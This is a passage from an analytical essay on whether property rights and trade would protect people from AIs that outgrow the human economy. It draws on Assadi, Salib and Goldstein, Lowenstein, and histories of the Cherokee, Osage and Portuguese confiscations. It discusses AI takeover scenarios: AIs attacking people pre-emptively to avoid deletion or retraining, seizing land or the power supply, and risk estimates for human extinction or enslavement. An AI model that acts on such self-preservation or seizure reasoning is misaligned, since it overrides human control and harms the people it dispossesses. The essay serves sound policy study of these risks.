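Assadi thinks people and AIs would be in a different position because they would have lived under the same property law for decades before the gap in ability became so wide. That requires AI to improve gradually. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI software will rapidly improve itself without waiting for new chips. He also expected a long period of cooperation because the models of late 2025 could not yet fully replace junior programmers, but that argument is already dated. He agrees that property rights would be little help if one AI, or a tightly coordinated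 group, outgrew the rest of the economy, because it would not need anyone else's trust.

A seizure need not take everything. President Thomas Jefferson planned to teach Native Americans modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then to pressure them into selling the rest. The Cherokees adopted modern farming, but white settlers kept moving onto their land, and Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and sent them to Oklahoma.

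Assadi considers Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not just, and Jackson's policy irrational, because it led other tribes to distrust the United States and made later wars worse. This seems right, but it is a problem for his argument. A settler who took a Cherokee field gained a farm, while the harm from the lost trust fell on the whole country. The seizure went ahead even though it was a mistake for the country.

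When Filan raised the possibility of partial seizures, Assadi accepted that some people would still lose their property in wars and revolutions. He distinguished this from the extermination that many people fear from AI. He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

For people without wages, however, a partial seizure could be as bad as a total one. If AIs took 90 percent of everyone's capital, someone who had $10 million would still have an income of $40,000 a year at a 4 percent return, but someone who had $400,000 would have only $1,600 a year.

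### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but their argument depends on AIs continuing to trade with people. They worry about AIs whose goals differ from their owners'. Under present law, a company can delete or retrain such an AI, so the AI has reason to attack before this happens, and people have reason to shut it down before it attacks. The table shows the payoffs in their model.

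| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A contract between people and AIs not to fight would not help, because a side that had destroyed the other would not face a court. A law against deleting AIs would not help much either, because it would burden people without directly benefiting them, so AIs would expect them to repeal it.

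In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, both sides have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

When future gains are discounted, trades that are too rare or too small can't give an AI enough reason to keep the peace, however many there are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, one trade a day forever is worth about 11,500 today, so peace is the better choice for an AI. But if there is only one trade a month, the total is worth less than 400, and the AI would do better to attack.

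People also need something to sell, and they could sell their land and minerals only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour had no value to AIs after that, the AIs' best strategy would again be to seize what people had.

They hope human labour will keep some value even if AIs are better at everything, and they explain that this depends on what AIs are short of. An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, because controlling robots would take chips it could put to better use. It could pay them with things that take few chips to provide. An AI short of energy would not hire them, because people need energy to live and the AI could do the same work with less. It would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

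The favourable case seems unlikely to last. AIs could relieve a shortage of chips by making more, which would use energy and materials that people also need. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore keep the peace while people still have useful work, but it offers little to people who live entirely on capital income. Assadi's argument is meant to cover them.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, but both groups had something to sell. Another of their examples fits Assadi's argument better. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that a financial stake in peace can change people's behaviour, though the voters were not deciding whether to rob someone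 who could not fight back.

Much of the world's wealth might pass to AIs under this proposal. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion piece by the same two authors, replies that free workers produce more than forced ones and that AIs with rights would make the economy grow faster. If AIs consumed half of everything but growth rose from 3 to 5 percent a year, it would take people about 36 years to catch up with what they would otherwise have had. The historical evidence comes from human workers, such as Russian serfs, and nobody knows whether AIs would respond to pay the same way.

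Windfall Trust would deal with any remaining inequality by taxing rich AIs. Arbel and colleagues offer a similar reassurance about AI-run companies, that people would still have the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But AIs strong enough to take human property could also refuse to pay the tax, so they would need some reason to obey tax law as well as property law.

### The land that fed the horses

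The historian Matthew Lowenstein is much more pessimistic. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, he argues that neither trade with AIs nor competition among them is likely to protect people. His main reason is opportunity cost, meaning what an owner gives up by not using something another way. At their peak in 1918, the horses and mules on American farms ate the produce of about 80 million acres. People were fond of horses, but not enough to set aside that much land for them forever.

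Competition between farmers did not protect horses, because every farmer could save money by replacing them. AIs with goals of their own could face the same incentive to displace people, even without hating them. An acre that earns $800 a year as a farm might earn $50,000 as part of a data centre.

Lowenstein's history also casts doubt on Assadi's hope that decades of cooperation would make AIs respect human property. People relied on horses for nearly 6,000 years. Railways increased the demand for them, because horses had to carry the extra goods and passengers to and from the stations. The relationship was at its best for horses shortly before it ended. Likewise, if AIs respected the property of useful people for a long time, we would learn little about how they would treat people who were no longer useful.

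Lowenstein's comparison with horses explains well why AIs would want the land, but we can't use it to predict whether they would respect people's claims to it, because horses never had a legal claim that anyone could respect or ignore. A farmer who wanted to stop growing oats for horses already owned the land, while an AI company that wants a family's ten acres has to buy them or find some way of taking them.

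AIs with enough political influence might take the land without breaking the law. Suppose a government taxed every acre at $49,900 a year. A data centre could just about pay this, but a farming family could not, and would have to sell for very little. Because the tax would apply to everyone equally, an AI that had invested its savings in computers would have no reason to think its own property would be taken next. Assadi's argument is weakest against rules like this, which apply to everyone but take property mainly from people.

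### When people do the taking

If AIs obeyed whoever controlled them, the danger to small owners would come from other people. A ruler with a robot army could confiscate shares. A company whose AI kept the share registers could lock small investors out, and they might struggle to prove what they had owned. Even if the AIs feared that their own property would be taken next, that would not matter, because they would not be making the decision.

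The people who made the decision might fear losing their own property next, but in the past this fear has not always been enough to prevent confiscation. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent. Its victims had to surrender everything they owned, and the Inquisition used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants could not recover what they had lent to someone in its prisons, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

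Assadi predicts this kind of loss of trust, but it did not stop the Portuguese Inquisition, which kept the money while the rest of the country lost the trade. The king and the nobles could do little about it. This happened even though the merchants were working and made up a large part of the country's commercial class.

The Osage Nation in Oklahoma had a much stronger legal claim. A 1906 law gave each enrolled member an equal share, called a headright, of the income from the tribe's oil and gas. By the early 1920s this had made the Osage some of the richest people in the world. But federal law limited how much of their own money many Osage could receive unless officials had judged them competent, and county courts put many under the control of white guardians. Some guardians overcharged them or stole from them. Other people married into Osage families and murdered their Osage relatives to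 inherit the headrights.

Congress responded in 1925 by barring people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osages with half or more Indian ancestry. The headrights survived and still pay out today, but many of the owners lost control of the money, and some lost their lives.

A legal title was therefore not enough to protect either the Osage or the Cherokees, who also needed courts that treated them as equals and a government willing to act against the people robbing them. Being useful protected the Aztec royal family because the Spanish themselves needed its help, but it did not protect the Portuguese merchants because the people who lost from the seizures could not stop them.

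Retired shareholders today keep their property without working. They own the same kinds of shares as other people, under the same laws, and most younger voters expect to retire too. A government could hardly take their shares without frightening other investors. People without work would be in a similar position if their property were held alongside that of powerful owners, for instance in the same funds, and if the law did not distinguish between them.

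The law could easily begin to distinguish between human and AI owners by testing their competence. When Oklahoma courts placed Native American property owners under guardianship in the early twentieth century, their findings of incompetence rested largely on prejudice. But if AIs became far better than people at managing money, a court could find, with good evidence, that every human owner needed a guardian.
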